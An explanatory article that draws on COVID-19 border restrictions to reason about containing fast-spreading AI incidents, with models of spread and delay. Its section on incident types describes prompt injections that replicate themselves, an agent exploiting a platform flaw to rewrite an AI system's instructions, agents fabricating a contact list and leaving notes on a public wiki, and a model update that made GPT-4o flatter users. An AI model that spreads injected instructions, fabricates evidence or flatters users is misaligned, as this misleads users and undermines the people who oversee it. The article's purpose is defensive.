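# COVID-19 travel restrictions and limits on AI deployment during a fast-spreading incident

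## The border closures of 2020 and the ways AI systems are connected

Travel restrictions limit people's movement between places or set conditions on it. Governments used them more widely during the COVID-19 pandemic than in any earlier outbreak. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* (Lee, Grépin and colleagues, 2021) reports that 25 per cent of countries or fewer adopted such measures in earlier outbreaks. During COVID-19, virtually every country did. Airlines also cut routes, often before their own governments acted.

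An organisation that runs an AI system faces a similar choice when the system turns out to be faulty or an attacker gains control of it. It can narrow the system's deployment scope, meaning who can use the system, where, for what, and with which tools and connections. Did the 2020 border closures change when the virus reached other countries and how far it spread there? And can the same reasoning help limit an AI system's reach while an incident is still growing?

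### How the closures unfolded

On 31 December 2019 Chinese health authorities notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The same day, Taiwan introduced a measure aimed at travellers from the city, the earliest of the 11,431 measures in the dataset behind *The adoption of international travel measures*, which covers all of 2020. The first reported case to cross a border reached Thailand on 13 January. North Korea imposed the first national restriction on cross-border movement on 22 January, according to the *COVID Border Accountability Project*, a hand-coded database of border closures.

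A day later, at 10:00 on 23 January, Wuhan suspended buses, the subway, ferries and long-distance coaches, closed its airport and railway stations to departures, and told residents not to leave without a special reason (Wuhan City Prevention and Control Headquarters, *Wuhan Travel and Movement Restrictions*, 2020). The authorities set no end date. Yang, Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of International Travel Controls for Delaying Local Outbreaks of COVID-19*, found that only 14 of 165 countries had travel controls on 23 January, and all 14 were only screening arrivals.

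Airlines acted next. On 29 January British Airways became the first flag carrier to cancel all its flights to mainland China, citing advice from the UK Foreign Office. By 1 February some 40 airlines in 29 countries and regions had suspended flights there, as Lu (2020) reported in *Airlines Cut Flights and Routes to China as Virus Fears Grow*. Airlines made some of the earlier cuts because demand was falling. They sometimes acted long before their governments did. Lee and colleagues note that the Dutch airline KLM stopped flying to Beijing and Shanghai on 29 January, seven weeks before the Dutch government introduced border restrictions.

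In the United States, airline suspensions and government restrictions came at almost the same time. Fortune (2020) reported that American Airlines halted its services to Beijing and Shanghai on 31 January, while Delta and United scheduled their last return flights for 5 February. Also on 31 January, the White House (2020) issued a proclamation barring entry from 2 February to most foreign nationals who had been in mainland China during the previous 14 days. Other countries, including Russia, Australia and Italy, also restricted travel with China around this time.

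These measures went against WHO's advice. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had 83 between them. In WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020), its emergency committee recommended no travel or trade restrictions "based on the current information available". By then over 60 per cent of WHO's member states had adopted some travel measure. The advice softened a little over the following month. WHO's *Key considerations for repatriation and quarantine of travellers* (2020), published on 11 February, accepted that short restrictions at the start of an outbreak may give unaffected countries time to prepare. On 29 February WHO (2020) still advised against restrictions on countries with outbreaks, saying that they are ineffective in most situations and may divert resources, though they might gain a country time,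 "even if only a few days". It also noted that several countries that had denied entry to travellers or suspended flights were now reporting cases.

Travel restrictions expanded beyond China in the last week of February, when governments began to target Italy, Iran and South Korea. Within three weeks, about 60 per cent of WHO's member states had measures against them. WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. On 17 March the European Council (2020) agreed a 30-day restriction on non-essential travel into the European Union. In the third week of March, 177 of WHO's 194 member states adopted new measures.

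How many countries actually closed their borders depends on what counts as closure:

- *The adoption of international travel measures* uses a strict test: no movement in or out by land, sea or air, or by all three. Six member states met it before 11 March and nearly 35 per cent within a month afterwards.
- Yang and colleagues found that 112 of their 165 countries, or 68 per cent, had closed completely about three weeks after 11 March.
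- The UN's tourism agency, in UNWTO's *World Tourism Remains At a Standstill as 100% of Countries Impose Restrictions* (2020), counted 156 of 217 destinations, or 72 per cent, as completely closed to international tourism on 27 April.

Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions. *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?* describes the five-level scale used by the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, one of Yang and colleagues' sources. The top level covers bans on arrivals from all regions as well as total border closures. A country that refuses tourists can still admit its own citizens and freight, and Lee and colleagues conclude that few if any countries completely sealed their borders.

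The fall in traffic is easier to establish. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, reported 1.8 billion passengers in 2020 against about 4.5 billion in 2019, a drop of 60 per cent. According to ICAO's *2020 passenger totals drop 60 per cent* (2021), April was the low point:

| Compared with 2019 | April 2020 | Whole of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| International passengers | −98% | −74% |
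| Domestic passengers | −87% | −50% |
| All passengers | −92% | −60% |

The passenger totals show that the 60 per cent figure covers all flights, although ICAO's opening sentence applies it to international traffic and UN News' *Air travel down 60 per cent* (2021) repeats this. These numbers also don't measure the effect of the restrictions alone, because lockdowns kept people at home and many who could still fly chose not to.

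### What each measure does

Lee and colleagues distinguish measures that determine whether people may travel, such as entry bans, flight suspensions and border closures, from measures that set the conditions on which they travel, such as screening and quarantine.

An entry ban applies to people, usually according to their nationality or where they have recently been. The US proclamation, like most such bans, had a long list of exceptions. It did not apply to US citizens or to travel from Hong Kong and Macau, and it exempted permanent residents, many close relatives of either group, and air and sea crew. But an entry ban applies whatever route a traveller takes, which matters because the 14,000 people a day who had been travelling to the United States from China included passengers on indirect flights.

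A flight suspension removes seats on a route, but anyone still willing and allowed to travel can change planes somewhere else. In January 2021, Canada and its airlines agreed to cancel direct flights to Mexico and parts of the Caribbean, but other airlines kept carrying passengers there indirectly. Full border closures, the bluntest of these measures, made up 3.5 per cent of the measures adopted in 2020, far less than public talk of "closed borders" suggests. Even so, almost 80 per cent of low-income countries had closed their borders by the end of the year, compared with about 40 per cent of high-income ones. One possible reason is that closing a border takes less administrative capacity than testing or quarantining each arrival.

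Screening lets people travel and tries to identify those who are infected, typically with a temperature check and a questionnaire. It misses travellers who are still incubating the disease and those who have taken fever-reducing medicine. Quarantine on arrival avoids this problem by keeping every traveller it covers away from other people until an infection would show, which WHO said in February 2020 could take up to 14 days. Quarantine was the most common measure of the year, at 21.8 per cent of the total.

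### How an AI system reaches its users

An AI model can reach its users by several routes, and the developer has more control over the model on some routes than on others.

The simplest case is a model hosted by its developer. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. Because every request goes to servers the developer controls, the developer can block one customer, switch off one tool or withdraw the model entirely.

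Many developers also sell their models through cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer other companies' models on their cloud platforms. The customer's account and contract are then usually with the cloud company, so a developer that wants to restrict the model there will generally need that company's cooperation. The cloud company may disagree about how urgent the problem is.

Other developers publish their model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Meta released its Llama models this way. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model privately, alter it and pass on copies. The developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but it cannot switch off the copies people already have.

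AI agents add another kind of connection. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts and observes the outcome. The software around the model turns its outputs into actions, feeds the results back in, and can hold an action until a person approves it. When one agent's output becomes another's input, through a message or a shared file, a fault in the first can spread to the second.

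Who can close that path depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. An insurer that uses agents internally to process claims controls all of them and can stop them. Companies whose agents interact on a shared platform have agreed rules, but no company can switch off another's agents. On the open internet, there is no central authority. Organisations already use agents to answer customers and write code, and some of these agents are beginning to deal with unknown counterparts online.

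Shared software packages are the least visible route. Programmers usually install ready-made packages from public registries, and a popular package can be part of thousands of products whose makers have no dealings with one another. If someone publishes a faulty or malicious version, it enters each product when that product next installs or updates the package. Removing the version from the registry prevents new installations but leaves existing ones in place.

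A single product can depend on several of these routes. A shop's customer service agent might use a model bought through a cloud partner, read documents with a public package, and exchange messages with a supplier's agent. Stopping the messages would not keep a problem from spreading through the package.

### Terms for describing spread

A node is anything the problem can affect and spread from, such as a country or city in the pandemic, or an agent, customer or server in an AI incident. A connection is any route from one node to another, such as a flight, a message, a shared file or a software package. *The effect of travel restrictions* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) models the pandemic this way. It divides the world into more than 3,200 populations, most of them centred on airports, and links them with airline data on how many people travel between each pair. AI systems have no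 equivalent of this airline data, at least on the open internet, where no one can record which agents interact with which.

An importation is the arrival of an infected traveller, or of an AI fault, at a node from outside. Seeding is an importation that starts spread inside the node. Many importations do not start spread, because an infected visitor may recover or go home without infecting anyone. On 30 January 2020, 18 countries outside China had confirmed cases, but the virus had passed from one person to another in only three of them. An AI agent that receives a malicious file but never acts on it or forwards it is like the other 15 countries.

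Three more terms describe how fast the trouble grows. The reproduction number, or R, is the average number of other nodes to which one affected node spreads the trouble. Growth continues while R is above 1. The generation interval is the time from when the trouble reaches a node to when that node passes it to another. The doubling time is how long the number of affected nodes takes to double during early growth. Epidemiologists apply all three terms to infected people within a city or country, so the unit in the pandemic figures is a person.

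For the early outbreak in China, Chinazzi and colleagues estimated an R of 2.57 and a doubling time of 4.2 days, assuming an average generation interval of 7.5 days. If ten people in a city are infected and nobody takes precautions, they infect about 26 others, who infect about 66 more. The total doubles five times in three weeks, from 10 to 320. If precautions cut R in half, to just under 1.3, the original ten infect about 13 people, who infect about 17, so the outbreak still grows, but much more slowly.

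The doubling time is shorter than 5.5 days because some people pass the virus on sooner than average, and the chains of infection they start grow faster than the rest. With an R of 2.57, the total would double every 5.5 days if every infection took exactly 7.5 days to produce the next ones.

R alone therefore does not measure how fast something spreads. If a fault passed between AI agents with the same R of 2.57 and the same relative variation in generation interval, but an average interval of ten minutes, the number of affected agents would double about every six minutes and go from 10 to 320 in under half an hour.

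## Finding out what is spreading and by which route

R and the doubling time describe trouble that affected nodes pass on to others, but some incidents grow just as steeply even when no node affects another. If a developer sends a faulty update to a million customers, a million systems can fail within an hour even though R is zero, because no system passed the fault to another.

Contagion is spread in which each affected node can affect others. In a common-source failure, many nodes fail at once because they all depend on the same faulty thing. Border closures are a remedy for contagion, so anyone who wants to use the same reasoning for an AI system first has to find out which of the two is happening.

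### When restricting connections makes sense

The argument for restricting connections during an incident depends on four conditions:

1. The trouble travels between nodes.
2. Whoever imposes the restriction controls most of the routes.
3. The restriction takes effect faster than the trouble spreads.
4. Someone does something useful with the time.

If a problem does not spread between nodes, a restriction causes all of its disruption and prevents nothing. If the problem spreads by routes the responder does not control, it gets around the restriction, as passengers did when they changed planes in a third country. A restriction that comes too late closes routes to places that already have the problem. Any delay only postpones the same harm unless people use the time to prepare or find a fix.

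A responder first needs to know whether the fault is spreading at all, because a wrong answer misdirects the whole response. The responder then measures how fast it spreads and decides when to act. Choosing which connections to cut is the point at which the responder tests whether they can control the routes. The value of the resulting delay depends on the work people do during it.

### Five kinds of AI incident

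AI incidents differ in what moves and by which connection, so cutting connections helps with some of them much more than with others.

| Incident | What moves | Connection | Does cutting it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text passed between agents | Instructions or false information | Messages, shared files, stored memory | Yes, where the responder controls the connection |
| Compromised package or stolen credential | Malicious code, or an attacker's access | Package registry, or any system the credential opens | Yes, for systems the attacker has not yet reached |
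| Faulty model or update | The fault itself | Developer to each user | Only on the link from the developer |
| Copied or downloadable weights | A complete working model | Downloads and file sharing | Only before copies circulate |
| Misuse technique | Knowledge | Posts, videos, conversations | Rarely |

Harmful text is the closest match to a virus. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads as part of its work, and the agent may follow them as if its user had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for attacking its own models, had found injections that reproduce. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in simulations copied the text into their own emails and files. OpenAI observed no effect outside the simulations.

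The text can also come from an agent's mistake rather than an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list and created an empty file with a matching name in the shared folder. Every agent that came across the file then treated it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

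Blocking messages between these agents would have left the file in place, along with whatever each agent had stored in its own memory. To stop harmful text from spreading, a responder therefore has to close every place where one agent writes and another reads, and some of those places belong to other people. In *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了*, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had left notes for one another on a public programmers' wiki, in more than 15,000 edits.

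A compromised package usually causes a common-source failure, because the products that install it do not pass the malicious code to each other. Responders can remove the bad version and tell build systems to keep using the previous one. But the incident becomes contagious if the code steals the publishing passwords of programmers who install it and uses them to copy itself into their packages. Responders then have to suspend publishing accounts as well as remove the original package.

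An attacker with a stolen credential can reach any system the credential opens. Revoking the credential closes all those routes at once, but it does not undo changes the attacker has already made. A single such change can turn a break-in into a common-source failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on insuring AI agents, gives the example of Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey with more than 40,000 users. According to the report, an autonomous agent exploited a flaw in the platform and within two hours could rewrite the instructions governing its AI. An attacker with that access could alter the system for all its users with one edit.

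Model weights are harder to contain than travellers, because a traveller is in only one place and can be turned back at a border, while anyone who downloads the weights can pass on copies. The developer cannot switch these copies off, so it would have to find every holder and persuade them all to delete the file. A single holder who refused could start it circulating again. Publishing a safer version does not solve this, because the people who want the dangerous behaviour have the least reason to switch.

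*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that risks from released weights spread internationally and irreversibly, and that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Its priorities include testing models for worst-case misuse before release, partly by deliberately retraining them for harm, and developing tools to trace harmful models already in circulation. Cutting a connection can still help with stolen weights, but only if the thief has not finished copying them or holds them on one known server.

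A misuse technique, such as a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, also spreads by contagion, since each person who learns it can teach others. The developer controls almost none of the routes by which it spreads. But if the developer hosts the model itself, it can retrain the model or add a filter that blocks the technique, which is more like vaccinating everyone on the same day than closing a border.

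That fix covers only one developer's models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) examines how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise a whole pool of models, and reports increasing evidence that models share exploitable defects. Distillation is part of the concern, because developers who train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs may pass on the larger model's weaknesses. A responder who has blocked a technique should therefore tell other developers about it.

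### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A clear example of a common-source failure comes from ordinary software. CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose Falcon software monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. The company regularly sends those computers small files describing new patterns to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Windows computers that received the file crashed.

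Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The effects were broad despite that small share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the losses in the United States at tens of billions of dollars.

The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon that expected patterns with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare them with. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the earlier pattern files, and the ones used in testing, had a wildcard in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July file had no wildcard there, so the software tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and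 Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

Each computer running Falcon received the file directly from CrowdStrike, and no crashed computer sent anything harmful to another. If every airline, bank and hospital using Falcon had cut its network links to all the others a minute after the release, their computers would still have crashed. Only disconnecting from CrowdStrike could help, and computers that happened to be switched off or offline during the 78 minutes had no problem when they came back.

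Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes but did not repair the computers that had already received it. Falcon starts early when Windows boots, so a computer could crash again before anyone could fix it. Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. On 29 July, ten days after the release, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows installations online was about 99 per cent of the number the week before the update.

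### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer sends a change to a small group first, watches for problems, and widens the group only if none appear. CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of Falcon, which went to its own staff and then to early adopters before other customers. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent pattern files to all customers at once, because it used them to respond quickly to new threats.

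If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1 per cent of computers and waited two hours before going further, the same 78-minute response would have limited the damage to about 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million. Each stage has to last longer than it takes to notice a fault and stop the release. With stages of 1, 10, 50 and 100 per cent at half-hour intervals, the file would have reached half the computers, or roughly 4.25 million, by the time CrowdStrike withdrew it.

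CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for pattern files, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. While a new pattern is in its first stage, however, most customers have no protection against the attack it describes. An AI developer faces the same problem when it releases a fix for dangerous behaviour in stages.

Staging also depends on somebody looking for the right problem, because a change in how a model behaves may be less obvious than a crash. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first tried the update on a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead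 because the trial users seemed to like it. None of the company's pre-release tests specifically measured flattery.

The full release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The small trial had given OpenAI a chance to stop the update before it reached everyone, but the company was measuring user approval, which flattery tends to increase.

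### Why copies of a model share a weakness

People vary in how easily a virus infects them. In a trial in 2021 and 2022, researchers gave the same dose of the same strain of the COVID-19 virus to 34 healthy young volunteers who had no antibodies showing previous infection. Eighteen developed a sustained infection and 16 did not (Wagstaffe, Thwaites and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-existing and early cellular immune factors correlate with functionally complete protection*). Differences in their immune systems before exposure seem to partly explain why the outcomes differed.

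Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so an input that causes one copy to fail will probably cause the others to fail too. Their behavior still varies somewhat, because a model's output is partly random and each copy may have different instructions and tools.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how far copies of a model make the same mistakes. They asked groups of agents to bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. They then calculated the correlation between the agents' errors, written ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when agents always err together. For N agents, the equivalent number of independent agents is:

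N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ten agents and the measured correlation of 0.70, this gives 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding agents barely helps because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, also about 1.4, so a thousand copies would provide hardly more independent judgement than two people who usually agree. These experiments used small models and questions about common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the correlation, so the exact figure will not apply to every system.

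One cause appears to be preference training, which makes models helpful by teaching them to favour the kinds of answers people rate highly. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this training. In the comparison they consider cleanest, the correlation rose from 0.56 before training to 0.80 after.

A shared weakness makes both kinds of incident worse. In a common-source failure, most users of the faulty model will have the fault. In contagion, the shared weakness raises R. Suppose each affected agent sends a harmful text to five others. If half would ignore it, R is 2.5, but if all five run the same vulnerable model, R is close to 5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a small number of models already support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single weakness can appear in all of these sectors at once.

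The evidence is mixed on whether a backup model from another company would help. When Begin and colleagues compared four families of small models, the error correlation was 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between different ones, which is a real improvement but still far from independence. However, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI agents in simulated financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. The second result is more worrying for anyone using current models, although the study doesn't establish whether the same pattern appears outside markets.

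Counting suppliers is therefore a poor measure of safety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point and recommends comparing how models behave. During an incident, a responder can make a simple version of this comparison by giving the harmful input to the backup model, in isolation, before moving users to it.

### Questions for the first hour

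A responder rarely has a full explanation within an hour, but can usually gather enough evidence to tell contagion from common-source failure. These questions are a reasonable place to start:

- What do the affected nodes share that the unaffected ones lack?
- Did each affected node receive something from another affected node before it failed?
- When did each failure begin?
- Does a clean, isolated copy of the system fail in the same way?

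Before an incident, organisations should list the components that agents might share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends that organisations keep a record of each agent's underlying model, prompt templates, tool definitions and reference documents, with version numbers. A change to any of these can affect every agent that uses it.

Unaffected nodes are often as informative as affected ones. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude's responses had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code (its programming tool) and two related products. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API did not have the problem, which suggested that the models themselves were not the cause. The investigation still took about a month.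 When several faults overlap, the affected users may have no single thing in common.

Contact between two failing agents does not by itself show that the failure spread from one to the other. Agents that work together usually run the same model, so they can make the same mistake without influencing each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes these independent errors from conformity, where agents adopt each other's answers. To show contagion, a responder needs to find the harmful text or file in what one agent sent and another received, and confirm that the second agent failed afterward.

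To study timing, epidemiologists plot new cases by the date each illness began. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes three typical shapes for the resulting curve. When people are exposed briefly to one source, such as a meal, cases rise quickly and fall gradually, mostly within one incubation period. When exposure continues, as with a contaminated food that stays on sale, cases rise slowly and may level off. When people infect each other, the curve shows a series of increasingly tall peaks, one incubation period apart.

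Real outbreaks seldom match these shapes exactly, and AI incidents add two complications. Agents can pass something on within minutes, so an hourly chart may merge several waves into one sharp rise that looks like a common source. Plotting failures by the minute helps with this. Customers also often install an update at different times, which makes a common-source failure look like gradual spread. To account for this, the responder can plot failures by the time since each customer installed the update.

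The most direct test is to start a fresh copy with the same model, software and instructions, but without messages, shared files or stored memory from other agents. If the copy fails on ordinary tasks, the cause is probably something all the copies share. If it works normally until it receives material from an affected agent, the problem is spreading between agents. The test can miss a fault that appears only after many hours or in unusual conditions, so one successful run does not rule out a fault in the model.

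### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

The response to COVID-19 began with a mistake of this kind. Many of the first known patients in Wuhan had worked at or visited the Huanan seafood market, which also sold live wild animals. Chinese officials initially reported no evidence of significant spread between people, which implied that patients had caught the virus from a source at the market. The authorities began disinfecting the market on 30 December 2019 and closed it on 1 January. By 5 January they had placed more than 160 close contacts of patients under medical surveillance and found no infections among them, according to *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections*.

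Closing the market was a sensible response to a common source, but the virus was already passing from person to person. *Initial Cluster of Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Infections in Wuhan, China* (Nishiura, Linton and Akhmetzhanov, 2020) re-examined the first 41 cases. The earliest patient had no known link to the market. The next three fell ill nine days later and two more five days after that, intervals that fit one person infecting another. Successive eight-day generations had 1, 3, 4, 27 and 6 cases.

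These numbers are too small to give a reliable R, and the estimates for successive generations ranged from 0.2 to 6.7. But the numbers are consistent with substantial spread between people in December. The shared link to the market did not rule out such spread, since visitors could have infected each other there. *Association between SARS-CoV-2 and metagenomic content of samples* describes a continuing debate over whether the market was the original source or a crowded place that amplified an existing outbreak.

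Nishiura and colleagues conclude that the focus on the market considerably delayed recognition outside China that travellers were carrying the virus, especially in the first half of January. They suggest this was partly because investigators expected the virus to spread mainly from animals, as MERS, another recently discovered coronavirus, does. Similarly, a team investigating an AI failure soon after dealing with a faulty update may suspect the latest update, check only customers who installed it, and so miss cases among other customers that contradict its explanation.

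If a responder mistakes contagion for a common-source failure, new cases will keep appearing after the suspected source is gone, some of them in nodes that never used it. If the responder mistakes a common-source failure for contagion, nodes with no connection to any affected node will fail, or cutting connections will not change the rate of new failures. Failures can appear some time after exposure, so the responder should allow for that delay before deciding that the diagnosis was wrong. People infected before a market closes will still fall ill afterwards, and a computer may already hold malicious code that has not yet run.

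## Calculating how much time a restriction buys

A restriction that stops half of the infected travellers leaving a growing outbreak delays the first arrival elsewhere by about one doubling time. After one doubling time the outbreak is twice as large, so half the traffic carries as many infected people as all of it did before. Stopping three-quarters of infected travellers delays the first arrival by about two doubling times, and stopping seven-eighths delays it by about three.

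If c is the share of travellers that the restriction stops, the general rule is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1/(1 − c))

The logarithm is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to the number in brackets. When c is 90 per cent, the number in brackets is 10, which takes about 3.3 doublings.

Scalia Tomba and Wallinga set out this reasoning in *A simple explanation for the low impact of border control* (2008). Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues found the same logarithmic pattern when they simulated the 2009 influenza pandemic in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread* (2011).

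### Deriving the formula

This derivation follows *Global disease spread* (Gautreau, Barrat and Barthélemy, 2008). A source city has N people, w of whom travel to the destination each day. The outbreak begins with one infected person and grows at a rate λ per day, so e^(λt) people are infected after t days. The doubling time is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

If infected people are as likely to travel as anyone else, the expected number of infected arrivals per day is:

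arrival rate = (w/N) × e^(λt)

Adding up this rate from the start of the outbreak gives the expected number of arrivals so far:

E(t) = (w/(Nλ)) × (e^(λt) − 1)

Each arrival is a separate chance event, so the probability that nobody infected has arrived by day t is e^(−E(t)). *Epidemic Arrival Times; Theory, Discussion, and Limitations* (2020) describes the resulting pattern as a waiting time whose rate rises exponentially. Gautreau and colleagues calculate the average date of the first arrival, which is approximately:

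mean first arrival = (1/λ) × (ln(Nλ/w) − 0.577)

A restriction changes only w in this expression, reducing it to (1 − c)w. This adds (1/λ) × ln(1/(1 − c)) to the date, which is the rule above written with λ instead of the doubling time. The added term does not depend on N or w, so destinations with heavy and light traffic gain the same delay, although the first case reaches those with heavy traffic sooner.

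Suppose the city has 10 million people, 1,000 of them travel to the destination each day, and infections double every 4.2 days, as Chinazzi and colleagues estimated for the early outbreak in China. On average, the first infected traveller arrives on about day 41, when roughly 900 people in the city are infected. A 90 per cent cut in travel delays the average first arrival to about day 55.

These are averages, and the actual arrival date depends heavily on luck. In this example its standard deviation is about 8 days, with or without the restriction. That rises to about 11 days if chance also affects the outbreak's first few infections, according to the variance in *Epidemic Arrival Times; Theory, Discussion, and Limitations*. A country whose first case comes a week later than expected therefore has little evidence that its restriction worked. Arrival dates from many places are more informative.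 *The Novel Coronavirus, 2019-nCoV, is Highly Contagious* (2020) used the dates on which the first infected travellers from Wuhan reached other provinces to estimate how fast the outbreak in Wuhan was growing.

The formula also works for seeding, even though many importations die out. *Fluctuation effects in metapopulation models* (2010) shows that allowing for failed importations is equivalent to multiplying the travel rate by 1 − 1/R. With an R of 2.57, the first seeding comes about three days after the first arrival on average, and the restriction delays both by the same amount.

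### How much time different cuts buy

The table applies the formula to an epidemic that doubles every 4.2 days and to an imagined AI fault that doubles every hour. The one-hour doubling time is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy, and real faults could spread much faster or slower.

| Share of traffic stopped | Doubling times gained | Epidemic (doubles every 4.2 days) | Imagined AI fault (doubles every hour) |
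|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.7 | 3 days | 44 minutes |
| 77% | 2.1 | 9 days | 2.1 hours |
| 90% | 3.3 | 14 days | 3.3 hours |
| 99% | 6.6 | 28 days | 6.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 42 days | 10 hours |

The 77 per cent row is close to the reduction in exported cases that Chinazzi and colleagues estimated for the closure of Wuhan. A four-week delay gives a government enough time to buy equipment and train staff. But if an operator blocks 99 per cent of the connections from a faulty group of agents at six in the evening, that delays the fault's escape only until about half past midnight.

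### Checking the formula against influenza models

Before 2020, most of the evidence on travel restrictions came from models of pandemic influenza. Bajardi and colleagues had an unusually good test case, because international traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40 per cent in May 2009, after the alert over a new H1N1 strain. They simulated the pandemic across 3,362 populations in 220 countries, matched the model to the dates on which the virus reached each country, and then ran it again without the fall in traffic. The fall had delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than 3 days on average. A 90 per cent cut would have delayed it by around two weeks.

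Their estimates of R and the length of infection imply a doubling time of about 3.8 days, for which the formula gives delays of 2.8 and 12.6 days. They also tried starting the restrictions at different times, from six weeks before the alert to the day after it. The delay stayed below 20 days in every country. This is what the formula predicts, because it does not include the date of the cut. As long as nobody infected has travelled yet, starting sooner adds almost no delay.

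*The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* (Caley, Becker and Philp, 2007) provides another check. It models a source region of 5 million people and calculates how long a second country would take to reach 20 simultaneous cases with 400 travellers a day, 100 (a 75 per cent cut) or 10 (a 97.5 per cent cut). The formula's predictions in this table use doubling times calculated from R and the model's average of 2.6 days between one infection and the next.

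| R | Doubling time | 75% cut: formula | 75% cut: model | 97.5% cut: formula | 97.5% cut: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 days | 9 days | 9 days | 24 days | 26 days |
| 2.5 | 2.0 days | 4 days | 3 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 3.5 | 1.4 days | 3 days | 3 days | 8 days | 7 days |

The agreement is close for such a simple rule, given that the model includes chance, flight times and outbreaks that fail to take hold.

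### The leak sets the limit

The leak is the share of traffic that still gets through after a restriction. Each time a government halves the leak, it delays the outbreak by one more doubling time. Raising the share of traffic blocked from 90 to 99 per cent therefore adds as much delay as raising it from zero to 90 per cent, even though it stops far fewer additional people. A restriction with many exceptions can cause most of the disruption of a full closure but only a small part of the delay.

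The leak has to include arrivals by every route. If 90 per cent of travellers come by air and 10 per cent by land, and a government stops 99 per cent of the air travellers only, about 11 per cent of all travellers still arrive. That buys 3.2 doubling times, compared with 6.6 if the government stopped 99 per cent of travellers on both routes. In one model reviewed by Ryu, Gao and colleagues (2020) in *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, a 99 per cent restriction on air travel alone added a week to the time between the first imported case and the hundredth. Including land travel raised the delay to between one and two weeks, and covering all transport raised it to two months. Similarly, if agents exchange 90 per cent of their material in messages and the rest through shared files, blocking every message buys at most 3.3 doubling times.

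The share of infected travellers stopped by screening can be a misleading measure of the delay it produces. Caley and colleagues modelled screening at both ends of a 12-hour journey, assuming it caught every traveller with symptoms. It still missed 26 per cent of recently infected travellers when R was 1.5, and 59 per cent when R was 3.5. The share missed rises with R because in a faster-growing outbreak more of the infected have only just caught the disease. With an R of 1.5 and 400 travellers a day, the formula would give a delay of more than 8 days for screening that misses 26 per cent, but the model gave only 3 days.

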